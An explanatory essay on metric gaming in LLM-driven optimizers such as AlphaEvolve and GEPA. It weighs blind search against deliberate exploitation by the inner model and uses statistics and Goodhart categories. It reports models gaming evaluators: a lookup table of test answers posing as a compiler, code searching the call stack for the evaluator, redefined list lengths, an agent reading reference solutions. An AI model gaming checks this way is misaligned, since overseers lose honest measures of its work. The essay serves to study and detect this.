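# When an AI-driven optimizer games its metric: is the search or the model inside it responsible?

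## The system, the suspects and the question

An AI-driven optimizer uses a large language model to improve a piece of text or code, such as a prompt, an algorithm, or the whole program that surrounds a chatbot or coding agent. The model proposes a changed version, an automatic *evaluator* (a set of tests, a simulator, a benchmark script or a second model acting as judge) scores it, a search procedure keeps the higher-scoring versions, and the process repeats. Such optimizers have produced new mathematics and faster software, but fairly often they also produce versions that score higher without doing their work any better.

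An *exploit* is a version of that kind, or the feature of it that raises the score without the improvement the score is meant to measure. Either of two parts of the optimizer could have produced it. The *outer search* generates many candidates, scores them and keeps the best, without needing to understand them. The *inner model* is the language model that writes the candidates, and it may understand a good deal. We can't tell from the score alone which part was responsible, because an accident and a deliberate trick can earn the same score.

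### One cycle of the optimizer

AlphaEvolve, a system from Google DeepMind, evolves computer programs. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe its cycle. The user supplies a starting program, with markers around the blocks that the system may rewrite, and a function that runs a program and returns one or more numbers. Then:

1. The search samples a parent program from the *archive*, its store of earlier candidates, along with a few others to serve as inspiration.
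2. It builds a prompt from these programs, their scores and usually the results of running them.
3. The inner model writes an edit to the parent, naming the lines to replace and what to put there.
4. The evaluator runs the edited program and scores it.
5. The program and its scores go into the archive, and the cycle starts again.

The archive favors high scores but also preserves variety, so that the search does not settle on one idea too early. Good results tend to build up over many rounds, and exploits can build up the same way. One of AlphaEvolve's best-known finds is a way to multiply two 4×4 complex matrices with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the previous best method. The changes behind AlphaEvolve's matrix results took 15 successive edits.

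Only step 3 involves any understanding of code. The other steps would run unchanged if the edits were random. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) stress in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* that the model's edits follow the logic of the parent programs and the human user's advice, rather than being "random character flips".

Optimizers differ in how much they show the inner model. GEPA tunes the prompts of systems that chain several model calls together. As Agrawal, Tan and colleagues explain in *GEPA* (2025), it runs a candidate on a small batch of tasks and collects a score and written feedback, which can include compiler errors or the rubric items that an answer failed. A "reflection" model reads all this and rewrites one prompt. If the new version beats its parent on the batch, GEPA scores it on a separate validation set. GEPA picks later parents from the candidates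 that lead on at least one validation task. The feedback improves the edits, but it can also expose parts of the scoring rubric to the model whose work the rubric scores.

*Meta-Harness* (Lee, Nair and colleagues, 2026) optimizes the *harness*, meaning the code, prompts, tools and memory around a fixed model. Its inner model is a coding agent (Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.6) that can read the source code, scores and execution traces of every earlier candidate. The paper reports that the agent read a median of 82 files per round in the most demanding setting. On a text-classification task, the median candidate reached 50.0% accuracy when the agent could read the traces, against 34.6% when it saw only code and scores. The agent could also learn about the evaluator from the same files that show why candidates fail.

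### Two places for a capable model

In that classification experiment, Claude edited the harness, and a different model, GPT-OSS-120B, ran inside it and produced the answers. A model that runs inside the harness is a *component model*. The inner model receives the history of scores and can redesign the pipeline. A component model typically receives one task at a time and cannot choose which candidate survives, though its tendencies still affect the outcome. Suppose a search keeps a prompt because it leads the component model to write long, confident answers that a judging model overrates. The component model produced the behavior and the search selected for it, but the inner model may never have identified this as the reason the prompt won.

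The information available to each model depends on which files it can open, and designers usually record that. *MoMHa* (Mukherjee and Tanjim, 2026) describes another harness optimizer, in which the inner model can open the file of 50 tasks used for scoring during the search but cannot see the 50 tasks reserved for the final test. A model can also serve as a judge within the evaluator, where exploits take advantage of its mistakes.

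### Two questions inside one

People often ask whether an optimizer "overfitted or cheated", which runs together two separate questions.

A score can rise without real improvement through overfitting or a loophole. In *overfitting*, the gain depends on the particular tasks or random noise in the scoring set, so it vanishes on fresh tasks. A *loophole* is a systematic flaw in the evaluator that rewards the wrong thing on fresh tasks too. *Held-out tasks* distinguish the two because the same evaluator scores them but the search never uses them. Lee and colleagues tried their best classification harness on nine new datasets, where it averaged 73.1% against 70.2% for the strongest hand-designed alternative. This is good evidence against overfitting. It would not reveal a loophole, although matching answers against fixed labels leaves little room for one.

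Sometimes there are no held-out tasks. For TerminalBench-2, a benchmark of 89 hard command-line jobs, Lee and colleagues searched and reported results on the same 89 tasks, because splitting such a small set would have weakened the search. Instead, they checked the winning harnesses for task-specific text, by hand and by pattern matching. This check catches crude memorization but not luck, which can add a surprising amount to the result when a search keeps the best of many noisy scores.

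The other question is how the optimizer found a loophole. In *blind discovery*, it found the loophole through trial and selection, and nothing in the system represented the evaluator. In *targeted exploitation*, the inner model represented how the evaluator works and used that representation to produce an exploit aimed at the flaw.

*Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (2026) describes a likely case of blind discovery. The search evolved rules for which parts of a language model's working memory to discard. The evaluator accepted the list of entries that a program chose to keep without checking that its length matched the memory budget. The search found an edit that did nothing and scored well, and such an edit is easy to produce by accident. The researchers added the missing check and reran the tests.

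*AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes a similar surprise in Rainbow Teaming, an evolutionary search for prompts that draw unsafe replies from a target model. A reward model gave each reply a numerical score for how unsafe it was. Some of the evolved prompts were so strange that the reward model rated safe replies as unsafe, and the search favored those prompts. Selection on the score is enough to explain this, even if no model was trying to fool the reward model. The team switched to a judge that compares replies with one another, which was more robust.

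For comparison, *Initialization Improves LLM-Driven Discovery* (2026) reproduces a program that Gemini 3.5 Flash wrote for a cloud-scheduling task. The program searched the call stack, the list of functions running at that moment, for names such as "sim", "eval" and "runner". It then tried to use those functions to test its options and keep the one that scored highest. Honest solutions scored at most about 0.01, while programs of this kind typically passed 0.015. It is hard to see how a model could write code that searches for an evaluator without some notion that one exists. This makes the program a good candidate for targeted exploitation, though we can't tell from the code alone how much the model knew about this particular evaluator.

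The search and the model probably both contribute in many cases. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026) warns that one exploit with an inflated score can dominate the choice of parents and spread through the population. The exploit then appears in the inner model's prompt as an example of success, and the model may copy or refine it. In Vesper, the system in that paper, a second agent inspects each candidate that passes evaluation, and any candidate it flags cannot become a parent.

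An inner model that can read the scoring tasks could deliberately copy their answers into the code. The gain would then vanish on held-out tasks, just as it does in ordinary overfitting, so a held-out test alone would not show whether the gaming was deliberate.

### What AlphaEvolve's users saw

For *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues followed 11 mathematicians who ran more than 2,300 AlphaEvolve experiments over three months. Exploits were a frequent nuisance, and one participant said that often, when an experiment seemed to be doing well, "it was cheating". The researchers think exploits in AlphaEvolve can be "particularly ingenious" because a language model writes the mutations. In their example, a user's run had created a new type of list and changed what "length" meant for it. An evaluator that checks the length of such a list gets whatever number the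 candidate's code returns. AlphaEvolve cannot edit the evaluation function, so the exploit had to work through the data the function accepted.

Georgiev and colleagues also report a "cheating phenomenon". Some programs exploited evaluators that checked a condition, such as whether a function is positive everywhere, at only a finite set of points. Others exploited unreliable answers from cheap models that the setup used.

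This is testimony from users and builders of one system, and nobody in the interview study compared exploits with and without a language model writing the edits. The claim about ingenuity is still easy to believe, since random changes to characters would almost never produce a working new class. It is less clear whether ingenuity is evidence of intent. A language model writes fluent Python whether or not an exploit is intended, so even accidental exploits will look competent. A redefined length does seem less likely to be an accident than an edit that does nothing.

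The same study describes two forms of what it calls "meaningless progress". Some candidates trick the evaluator, for instance by returning an unexpected type, and some scores creep upward by chance. Users had trouble with the second form as well, and one could not tell whether a result was "just a lucky configuration" or a new strategy worth understanding.

### Cause and representation

The model could be responsible in two senses, and either can be true without the other. It may have caused the exploit, in that the exploit would not have appeared without it, or it may have represented the evaluator internally.

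Targeted exploitation requires that the model represented the flaw in the evaluator and that the exploit appeared for that reason. An inner model may be indispensable only because nothing else in the system can write valid code, even if it doesn't represent the evaluator. A model may also mention the flaw in its reasoning while the winning exploit descends from an older, accidental candidate that the search would have kept anyway.

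Finding the cause of an exploit requires rerunning the system with one part removed or replaced. To remove the outer search, an investigator can use *independent sampling*, which draws candidates from the inner model with no history, archive or feedback. Lee and colleagues made this comparison for accuracy. With equal numbers of evaluations, the best independent sample scored 44.2% on the search tasks, slightly above the 43.3% from OpenEvolve, an open-source evolutionary optimizer, while Meta-Harness reached 56.7%. Evolution raised the median candidate's score from 34.0% to 39.1% but did not improve the best score. The same design, counting exploits instead of measuring accuracy, would show how far an exploit depends on the search. The search and the model may both be necessary for an exploit, or either may be sufficient alone.

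Evidence about representation has to come from what the model saw, what it wrote, and how its behavior changes when its information about the evaluator changes. Inner models can reason about why scores change. After two harness changes made results worse on TerminalBench-2, the agent in Meta-Harness hypothesized that a prompt edit common to both had caused the drop, tested the other changes separately, and moved to a safer design. That was honest engineering, but a model that can do this could apply the same reasoning to a scoring script.

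The pure cases lead to different expectations:

| Observation | Overfitting | Blind discovery | Targeted exploitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain on held-out tasks | Vanishes | Remains | Remains |
| Gain after repair of the evaluator's flaw | Little change on the original tasks | Vanishes | Vanishes |
| Inner model loses its information about the evaluator | Little change | Little change | Exploit becomes rarer |
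| Independent sampling | Smaller gain if fewer candidates compete | Exploit is rare | Exploit may appear in early samples |
| Code and reasoning | No sign of interest in the scoring | Exploit resembles a slip | Refers to the evaluator or its flaw |

None of these is decisive alone. A model might need the archive's past scores to work out how the evaluator behaves, in which case targeted exploitation would also disappear under independent sampling. Hiding the evaluator's code may conceal little if the model can guess what such code usually looks like.

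### Goodhart's four kinds

The idea that a measure fails once people optimize it goes back to the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse once people try to use them for control. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) separates four mechanisms by which this happens. In its setup, a "regulator" wants to increase a goal *G* but can only select by a proxy *M*.

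*Regressional* Goodhart is the simplest kind. If *M* = *G* + noise, selecting for high *M* also selects for high noise, so *G* tends to fall short of *M*. This applies to any inexact measure. When the noise is specific to particular tasks or a particular run, the result is overfitting. But the mismatch can also be stable. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of drafting basketball players on height alone, and the mismatch between height and ability would persist in a new set of games. Regressional Goodhart therefore includes some gains that persist on held-out tasks.

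In *extremal* Goodhart, selection pushes candidates into a region where the old relation between proxy and goal no longer holds, as when a wind gauge reads too low in winds beyond its design limits. Rainbow Teaming's strange prompts are a good example. *Scientific discovery as meta-optimization* (Zhang, Sipling and Di Ventra, 2026) describes another. A solver for logic problems may look fast at 100 variables but scale badly beyond 1,000, so a score from small problems can favor the wrong solver. Regressional and extremal failures need only selection pressure, so overfitting and blind discovery fit most naturally under these two types.

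*Causal* Goodhart arises when an intervention breaks the link between proxy and goal. Its most direct form is metric manipulation, as when a teacher changes the grades. The list with a redefined length is similar, but in Manheim and Garrabrant's scheme the regulator intervenes, whereas here a candidate program does, and a blind search can select such a program. Classifying an exploit as metric manipulation describes what it does without explaining how the optimizer found it.

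*Adversarial* Goodhart involves another agent with goals of its own, and comes closest to targeted exploitation. Manheim and Garrabrant divide it into two varieties. In one, an agent pursues its own ends knowing what the regulator will select for. In the other, the "cobra effect", the regulator rewards an agent by the metric and the agent finds an unforeseen way to raise it. The name comes from a story about a bounty on dead cobras in colonial India that led people to breed them. An inner model told to raise a score fits the cobra effect better, because it can target the evaluator's flaw without any hidden purpose. Whether a model has such a purpose matters a great deal when many AI services work together.

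The categories often occur together, as the explanations for an exploit do. The adversarial category has become harder to set aside. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) left it out of its experiments on the grounds that its models were not powerful enough for adversarial strategies, and cautioned that its results might not hold for models that were. Four years later, Gemini's scheduling program searched the call stack for its evaluator.

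## How far a search can inflate a score without understanding it

An optimizer that keeps the best of many scored candidates will usually report a gain, even if none of them is better than the program it started from. An investigator can estimate the size of that gain, and there is little reason to blame the inner model unless a suspicious result exceeds it. A search can also find a real flaw in the evaluator by chance, so loopholes need a separate calculation.

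### The best of many equal candidates

Suppose an optimizer produces *N* candidates that all have a true accuracy of 50%, and scores each of them on *m* tasks. Each score is the true accuracy plus sampling error. The typical size of that error, the standard error, is √(0.5 × 0.5 / *m*). On 100 tasks this is 5 percentage points, so a single candidate will usually score between 40% and 60%.

But the search reports the highest score, which stays below some value *x* only if all *N* scores do. If each candidate independently stays below *x* with probability *F*(*x*), all *N* do with probability *F*(*x*)^*N*. For 1,000 candidates, this probability reaches one half when *x* is about 3.2 standard errors above the mean. On average, the best of 1,000 scores is 3.24 standard errors above the mean, or about 66%. On 100 fresh tasks, the winner's expected score is 50% again, because its high score came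 from luck on the original tasks.

The same calculation for other numbers of candidates and tasks gives these expected winning scores:

| Candidates | 25 tasks | 100 tasks | 1,000 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 65% | 58% | 52% |
| 100 | 75% | 62% | 54% |
| 1,000 | 81% | 66% | 55% |
| 10,000 | 87% | 69% | 56% |

The number of tasks affects inflation much more than the number of candidates does. If the errors of *N* candidates are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the expected inflation is at most σ√(2 ln *N*), which grows very slowly with *N*. Cutting the number of tasks to a quarter doubles σ.

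The table assumes that the candidates' errors are independent, which is rarely true in an optimizer. A child program often differs from its parent by a few lines and passes and fails mostly the same tasks. If the errors of every pair of candidates have correlation ρ, the candidates share some of their luck, and only the remainder, with standard deviation σ√(1−ρ), can separate their scores. At ρ = 0.75, the winner's expected advantage on 100 tasks falls from 16 points to 8. The starting program shares the common luck too, so it cancels when the winner and the starting program run on the same tasks. For a single round of selection, assuming independence therefore overestimates how much of the winner's advantage could come from chance.

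Real candidates also differ in quality. If their true accuracies vary with standard deviation τ, and both quality and error are roughly normal, about τ²/(τ²+σ²) of the winner's lead is real. When τ and σ are equal, half the lead should remain on fresh tasks. Sometimes the real difference is almost zero. *Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific* (2026) examined 152 candidates from 12 runs of a prompt optimizer and compared the best candidate in each archive with the one the optimizer returned. After correcting for the use of noisy scores to pick the "best" candidate, it estimated the difference at −0.001 and ruled out anything above 0.011.

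*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) measured the inflation in GEPA, the prompt optimizer described earlier. On Banking77, a dataset of customer questions to classify, GEPA's final program scored 12.7 points higher on its validation items than on held-out ones with 64 validation items, and 5.2 points higher with 256. On TREC, another question-classification dataset, the gaps were 4.5 and 0.0 points. Under the square-root rule, four times as many items should halve the inflation, and both drops were somewhat larger than that. The held-out gain was no smaller with 64 items than with 256, so the smaller validation set exaggerated the improvement without making the final program worse.

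A language model can seem better at proposing candidates than it is because it proposes few of them. *Semantic Synthesis over Brute-Force Search* (2026) compared language-model proposals with brute-force search over transformations for training image classifiers. In one setting, the low-compute scores used for selection had almost no correlation with results after retraining, and brute force had the highest selection scores but the lowest retrained results. The language models proposed between 10 and 270 candidates, compared with thousands for brute force, so chance had less opportunity to inflate their best scores. As the paper notes, testing whether the models' proposals were better or just fewer would require a control that draws equally few candidates at random from the brute-force pool.

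### Scoring on the same tasks again and again

So far we have treated the candidates as if they all existed before scoring began. In an evolutionary run, however, each round builds on the previous winners, so their luck on the scoring tasks can pass to their descendants and accumulate.

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, gave each of 20,000 records 10,000 random attributes and a random label, so no classifier could be expected to beat 50% on new records. They split the records into a training set and a holdout set, kept the attributes whose chance correlation with the label had the same sign in both, and built a classifier from a vote of the 500 most strongly correlated. It scored over 63% on both sets. The holdout could no longer be used to detect the overfitting because they had already used it to choose the attributes.

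Their remedy is to give the analyst access to the holdout only through an algorithm called Thresholdout. If the training and holdout scores roughly agree, it returns the training score, which reveals little about the holdout beyond that agreement. If they disagree, it returns the holdout score with some noise added and counts the query against a fixed limit. In the random-label experiment, this prevented overfitting to the holdout.

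*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) studies the same problem on machine learning competition leaderboards. For *k* classifiers chosen in advance and *n* test examples, the chance that at least one score is wrong by more than ε is at most 2*k* exp(−2ε²*n*). The largest error is therefore of order √(log *k* / *n*), which grows slowly with *k*, as in the table above. The error can grow far faster when later submissions can depend on earlier scores.

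Their attack submits *k* random lists of yes-or-no answers, discards those that score below 50%, and takes a majority vote among the rest on each example. Each remaining list matches the hidden answers slightly more often than chance, with an advantage of order 1/√*n*. Combining about *k*/2 such lists multiplies that advantage by roughly √*k*, so the final list's lead over 50% grows in proportion to √(*k*/*n*) until it nears a perfect score. With 1,000 examples and 1,000 submissions, the vote should score about 71%, compared with 55% for the best single list. On fresh examples, both have an expected score of 50%. The attack works without reading the questions, so even a large adaptive gain does not require any understanding of the tasks or the evaluator.

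The Ladder, Blum and Hardt's defense, publishes a new score only if it beats the previous best by a clear margin, and otherwise repeats the old score. Only a limited number of such improvements can fit between the worst and best possible scores, so the participant gets little information to exploit. The guarantee is still rather weak. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) calculated that guaranteeing an error of 0.01 takes a million examples, though the method may do better in practice. *Climbing a shaky ladder* (2017) modified the majority attack to work against the Ladder too, and found that adding a little random noise to the published scores mostly neutralizes the attack.

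Blum and Hardt examined 1,785 submissions by 200 teams to a photo-quality contest on the competition site Kaggle and found that ordinary participants, unlike these attackers, overfit little. They suggest that someone who uses the test set only to check for a clear improvement over the previous best is effectively following the Ladder.

An optimizer that learned only whether each candidate was accepted would have similar protection. GEPA and Meta-Harness reveal much more, so the figures in the single-round table may be too low for a long run. Their scores would inflate at the √(*k*/*n*) rate only if they combined lucky fragments as efficiently as the attack does. *Gaming Without an Attacker* (2026) describes language-model search as the program-writing version of this problem, in which the overfitting ends up in the program itself.

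An easy precaution is to choose the final candidate on a validation set of tasks that played no part in the search. *LLM-Guided Evolutionary Search for Constraint Model Reformulation to Improve Solver Efficiency* (2026) did this for programs that restate logic puzzles and scheduling-type problems so that a solver finishes sooner. Every search strategy tested produced a larger speedup on held-out problems with this method than with keeping the fastest candidate on the training problems. Because the validation set is used to choose the final candidate, an unbiased estimate of that candidate's performance still needs a third set.

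### Stumbling on a loophole

A loophole still works on fresh tasks, so it matters how likely a search is to find one. If a single draw from the inner model contains the exploit with probability *p*, then *n* independent draws all miss it with probability (1−*p*)^*n*, and at least one contains it with probability 1−(1−*p*)^*n*. For an exploit that turns up once in a thousand draws, that probability is about 10% after 100 draws and 99.97% after 8,000. The search will keep the exploit if it outscores the legitimate candidates.

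*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) gives a bound, credited to Beirami and colleagues, on how far keeping the best of *n* draws can shift the distribution of a model's output. The shift is measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. It is at most log *n* − (*n*−1)/*n*. When there are no ties, a candidate that outscores a fraction *u* of all possible draws becomes *n* *u*^(*n*−1) times as likely to be the output. The divergence is the average logarithm of that factor over the selected outputs, which is exactly log *n* − (*n*−1)/*n*.

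With natural logarithms, the bound is 3.6 for 100 draws and 8.0 for 8,000. Making a one-in-a-thousand exploit certain requires a divergence of only log 1,000, or 6.9, so a limit on divergence offers little protection against an exploit that the model already produces now and then. The divergence also doesn't measure whether selection is harmful. Wahi points out that an evaluator that adds the same constant to every score still ranks the candidates correctly, so selection does no damage.

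Both formulas assume independent draws from an unchanging source. An evolutionary search can reach much rarer exploits if the intermediate steps raise the score. Suppose an exploit needs two edits, each with a probability of one in a thousand. The probability of drawing both at once is one in a million, so 8,000 draws would find the exploit less than 1% of the time. But if the first edit alone raises the score, the archive saves it, and a search that keeps returning to that parent needs only about a thousand more draws to find the second. The length-redefining list in AlphaEvolve could have arisen this way if some earlier version had already raised the score.

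The formula is limited as a test of blame because *p* depends on the inner model. A model that understands the evaluator may produce the exploit in one draw out of five, while a model that merely writes careless code may produce it in one out of a thousand, and the formula doesn't distinguish between them. It does show that a single exploit among thousands of candidates is weak evidence that the model aimed for it, while the same exploit among the first ten is hard to explain with a small *p*. Independent sampling with the same compute budget can estimate *p* directly.

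Wahi reports that, in a production system, changing a prompt raised the pass rate on one of a judging model's criteria from 23.1% to 80.0%. The new prompt used the judge's preferred vocabulary, but the system's precision at finding defects, its actual job, did not change. Either selection based on the judge's verdicts or a model that had worked out which outputs the judge would pass could have produced this result.

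### Evolution without a language model

Older evolutionary systems contained no model that could be responsible for gaming a metric. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2020), by Lehman, Clune and colleagues, collects researchers' anecdotes about these systems. In one, GenProg, which repairs software by random mutation and selection, had to fix a sorting program, and the tests checked whether the output was in order. GenProg produced a program that always returned an empty list, which counts as sorted. In another run, the tests compared the program's output with a file of correct answers, and the evolved program deleted the file and output nothing.

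The collection also includes a case that looks like deception. In Avida, a simulated world of self-copying programs, Charles Ofria wanted to stop mutations from speeding up replication. Ofria tested each mutant in a separate environment and removed any that copied itself faster than its parent. Replication sped up anyway, because the programs had evolved to recognize the inputs of the test environment and stop copying themselves there.

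Code that behaves differently under test can therefore arise without a mind designing it. But Avida went through enormous numbers of small programs, and each slight improvement in avoiding the test was rewarded immediately. Random edits would need a very long run, or a series of rewarded intermediate steps, to produce the call-stack search in Gemini's cloud-scheduling program.

A search can exploit properties of a chip that nobody has described to it, as Adrian Thompson showed in 1996 when he evolved a circuit on a reprogrammable chip to tell a low tone from a high one. The winning circuit had no clock, relied on some cells with no wired path to the output, and worked less well when Thompson moved it to another part of the same chip. The search had scored every candidate in one place, so moving the circuit revealed its dependence on that location. Testing it on new tones would not have, because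 the circuit really could tell the tones apart.

*Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (Metoyer, 2026) shows both kinds of inflation in one system. Metoyer searched for reward functions to help a learning agent solve small grid puzzles. Each candidate was 12 numbers that determined how much reward the agent received for events such as picking up an object or opening a door. An evolutionary method called CMA-ES and a plain random search each evaluated 120 candidates, using three training runs per puzzle. Metoyer then retested the top three from each method on ten new runs per puzzle.

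In fresh runs, the scores of all three CMA-ES finalists fell, the best from 0.707 to 0.587, and those of all three random-search finalists rose. The falls look like the winner's curse, but Metoyer acknowledges that this would not explain the rises. The fresh runs used different random seeds for the two groups, which may have contributed.

Metoyer also retrained agents on the CMA-ES reward in a world with one new action, which reset the agent's internal "needs" and so produced unearned reward. Average success over training fell from 0.829 to 0.136, below the 0.286 of agents that received only the ordinary task reward. The reset was not available during the search, so the search could not select against rewards that were vulnerable to it. Late in training, the agents used the reset on 7.9% of steps, less often than random play would, so the drop in success is stronger evidence of the vulnerability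 than how often they used the reset.

### More steps, more gaming

The best-known figures on gaming in AI-driven optimizers come from *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents*, a 2026 study by the company Weco AI. Three models (Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.1-Codex and Claude Opus 4.5) improved code over 100 steps of tree search. On KernelBench, the search scored GPU code by how fast it ran in isolation, and the researchers then measured whether it sped up the training of a whole model. On ALE-Bench, a set of hard scheduling and packing problems, the search scored code on a few test cases, and the researchers then tested it on the full hidden set.

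An optimization counted as reward hacking if the visible score improved and the hidden one did not. By this standard, 73.8% of optimizations on KernelBench and 46.8% on ALE-Bench were hacks. These rates are weak evidence of intent. On ALE-Bench, according to the study, hacking means overfitting to the visible cases, which selection alone can produce. On KernelBench, a kernel could be genuinely faster and still not speed up training measurably because it accounts for a small part of the work. Other cases were real exploits, such as edits that disable gradients or work only for a narrow range of input shapes.

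On KernelBench, the gap between the share of tasks with a visible improvement and the share with a real one grew with the length of the search, from 26.4% at 10 steps to 57.8% at 100. The abstract calls this gap the percentage of reward hacking.

This kind of growth is equally consistent with a blind search and a scheming model. In a blind search, more steps mean more draws, so luck inflates the best score more. More steps also give the search more chances to build on an exploit already in the archive, while honest improvements become harder to find. With a scheming model, a longer history provides more evidence about what the evaluator rewards, and the model may try to exploit the scoring once it runs out of honest ideas.

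A rough calculation shows that the growth requires little of the model. If every task had the same fixed chance of a hack at each step, 26.4% after 10 steps would imply about a 3% chance per step and 95% after 100 steps. The observed rise is much slower. The comparison is loose because the figures measure a gap rather than first discoveries, but blind discovery could easily account for the rise, especially if some tasks have no exploit within reach.

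The researchers also had the models periodically review their own search history for signs of gaming. On KernelBench, these reviews reduced the rate of gaming from 78.5% to about 60% under two of the four schedules tried and did not help under the other two. On ALE-Bench, a review after every improvement raised the rate from 44.1% to 64.8%. If the hacks were mostly deliberate, asking the models to look for them might have had a more consistent effect, though a model could also ignore its own review.

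*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) reprints this study as an appendix and describes it as a previous version of the work. Both come from the same team, so neither independently confirms the other, but the experiments differ. In SpecBench, coding agents build 30 systems, ranging from a small parser to an operating-system kernel. The visible tests check features one at a time, and the hidden tests combine them. The difference between the two pass rates is called the "reward hacking gap".

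Nearly all the agents passed nearly all the visible tests, and the gap persisted however long they searched. In the worst tenth of runs, it grew by about 27 points for each tenfold increase in the size of the reference program. Most of this was unfinished engineering. One typical database handled each type of query correctly and passed every visible test, but passed only 35% of the hidden ones because its parts did not work together. Zhao and colleagues also tested a C compiler that Claude had written under human supervision and that nobody had optimized on SpecBench. It still had a 14.5-point gap, mainly because it accepted invalid programs. A gap of that size can evidently arise without anyone gaming SpecBench's tests.

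Deliberate exploits were rare, but one was striking. Asked for a C compiler, the coding agent Codex ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler, stored the outputs in a 2,900-line table, and wrote a "compiler" that looked up the answers. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a genuine compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones, but the search discarded it in favor of the table. The baseline in this section explains very well why the table won, but it cannot explain where the table came from, because luck would not produce a lookup table of test answers.

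### What the search selects on

More search does not always lead to more gaming. Two 2026 studies sampled several options from a model at each step and kept the best one, but got opposite results.

*Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking* (Khattar, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies a simulated robot. The model proposed up to 75 short sequences of movements, a physics simulator predicted the result of each, and the robot carried out the one with the highest predicted reward. The researchers deliberately introduced errors into the predictions. On a task with a frying pan, raising the number of proposals from 5 to 75 increased the predicted reward of the chosen action from 0.119 to 0.196, while its true reward fell from 0.004 to slightly below zero.

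Across all 60 cases, increasing the number of proposals from 1 to 75 raised safe completion only slightly, from 43.8% to 47.0%. With an accurate simulator, it would have reached 49.8%. But under random position errors, a rule that rejected every action predicted to be unsafe still let through 95 unsafe actions with 5 proposals and 161 with 75. The model that proposed the movements stayed fixed and never received the scores, so the increase came from selecting among more proposals, not from the model aiming at the simulator's errors.

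*On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents* (Bhandari, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.1. At each turn, one model proposed four or eight actions, and a second model chose the one most likely to make genuine progress. The agents passed more tests with this selection. An AI judge with access to the full records looked for cheating among the 2,300 successful attempts and flagged 17. It flagged 0.9% of successful attempts without selection and 0.7% with it, and fewer cases with eight options than with four.

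The robot's search selected on the same faulty score that the researchers were checking for inflation. In the command-line study, a model selected actions without using the test result, so an action that would have fooled the tests was no more likely to be chosen for that reason. This protection depends on the selecting model's judgment. On one ambiguous task, the model reasoned that the benchmark's public code probably defined the expected answer, and over several turns it chose actions that downloaded the code and read the reference solution.

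## Reading the exploit and the model's reasoning

We can tell from the code alone, without statistics, that Codex's table of stored outputs was a way around the tests. Most exploits are harder to interpret. When we can see at a glance why an exploit works, the model may have seen it too, but we need to read the code and the model's reasoning carefully before concluding that it did.

### An order of inspection

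An investigator can go through the evidence in this order:

1. Establish what the exploit does. Find the edit that first introduced it, and undo parts of that edit until the score drops.
2. Work out what a programmer would have to know about the evaluator to write that edit.
3. Check whether the inner model could have had that knowledge, from its prompt, the files it could open, the feedback on earlier candidates or its general training.
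4. Read what the model wrote before it produced the edit.

The first edit matters more than the winning program, because later edits may have tidied up the exploit and added comments explaining it, which can make an accident look deliberate. The model's own account is best read last, because someone who has just read a fluent explanation will find it hard to see the edit as a slip.

Writing an exploit can take much less knowledge than predicting that it will improve the score. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes an optimizer that tuned the instructions of a judge, a model that rated code quality from 1 to 5. One edit replaced the scoring rubric with a placeholder. The judge stopped returning ratings in the expected format, so the harness silently recorded a 3 for everything. A constant 3 happened to be closer to the human ratings than the judge's original scores were,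 so the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 and the search kept the edit.

A model would have needed information about the fallback score and the rough distribution of human ratings to plan this, but it could have done it by accident just by abbreviating a long passage, which language models often do. An exploit that raises the score in an intricate way can therefore have a very simple origin.

### A missing step and a borrowed evaluator

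The edit in *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* was just as easy to make by accident. The evolved programs had to discard most of a language model's working memory (88% in the final test) while keeping its answers accurate. Each program was supposed to rank the entries in memory and cut all but the best. In two of four runs, the inner model rewrote the selection step and left out the cut, so the program kept everything. These programs scored 95.6 on a test of long-text tasks, almost the same as the 95.7 the model scored with its full memory. When the researchers restored the cut, the scores fell to 68.2 and 27.0.

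A programmer can forget a step like this without knowing anything about the evaluator. The model might still have dropped it on purpose because a program that keeps everything loses no accuracy, but accidents alone could explain the number of cases. The same omission appeared once more in a later, longer run, and by then the five runs had made at most about 3,300 edits. If the model accidentally dropped the step in one edit out of a thousand, we would expect about three cases, as the researchers found.

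The later case looks more suspicious, because the edit changed a function marked as off-limits by comments in the file. However, the search software accepted edits anywhere in the file, and its default prompt contained an instruction to improve the program but nothing about the restriction. The inner model also ran with its reasoning switched off, so there is no reasoning to read. It could still have represented the flaw internally, but blind discovery explains everything we know about these runs.

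In *Initialization Improves LLM-Driven Discovery*, a program searched the call stack to try to use its evaluator as an oracle, which is much harder to explain as a slip. The CloudCast task was to find a cheap way to transfer data between cloud providers. The score was 1/(1 + cost in dollars), so lower costs scored higher. The best legitimate programs had costs of about $99, while the exploits typically had costs below about $66.

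To write this, a programmer has to assume that another program is running the code, that that program can compute the score, and that the code can reach it. A careless edit to a scheduling algorithm would not produce that combination. The search also could not easily have built it up in small steps, because code that lists the running functions and does nothing with them earns no extra score.

Gemini 3.5 Flash, the inner model, could have written the exploit without having seen this particular evaluator. The program tried several generic names, which looks like a guess at what programmers usually call such functions, and a model can learn that from its training data. Good schedulers often simulate their options before choosing one, so Gemini may have treated the evaluator as a convenient tool and not regarded using it as cheating. The code is strong evidence that the model represented an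 evaluator, but much weaker evidence that it meant to deceive anyone.

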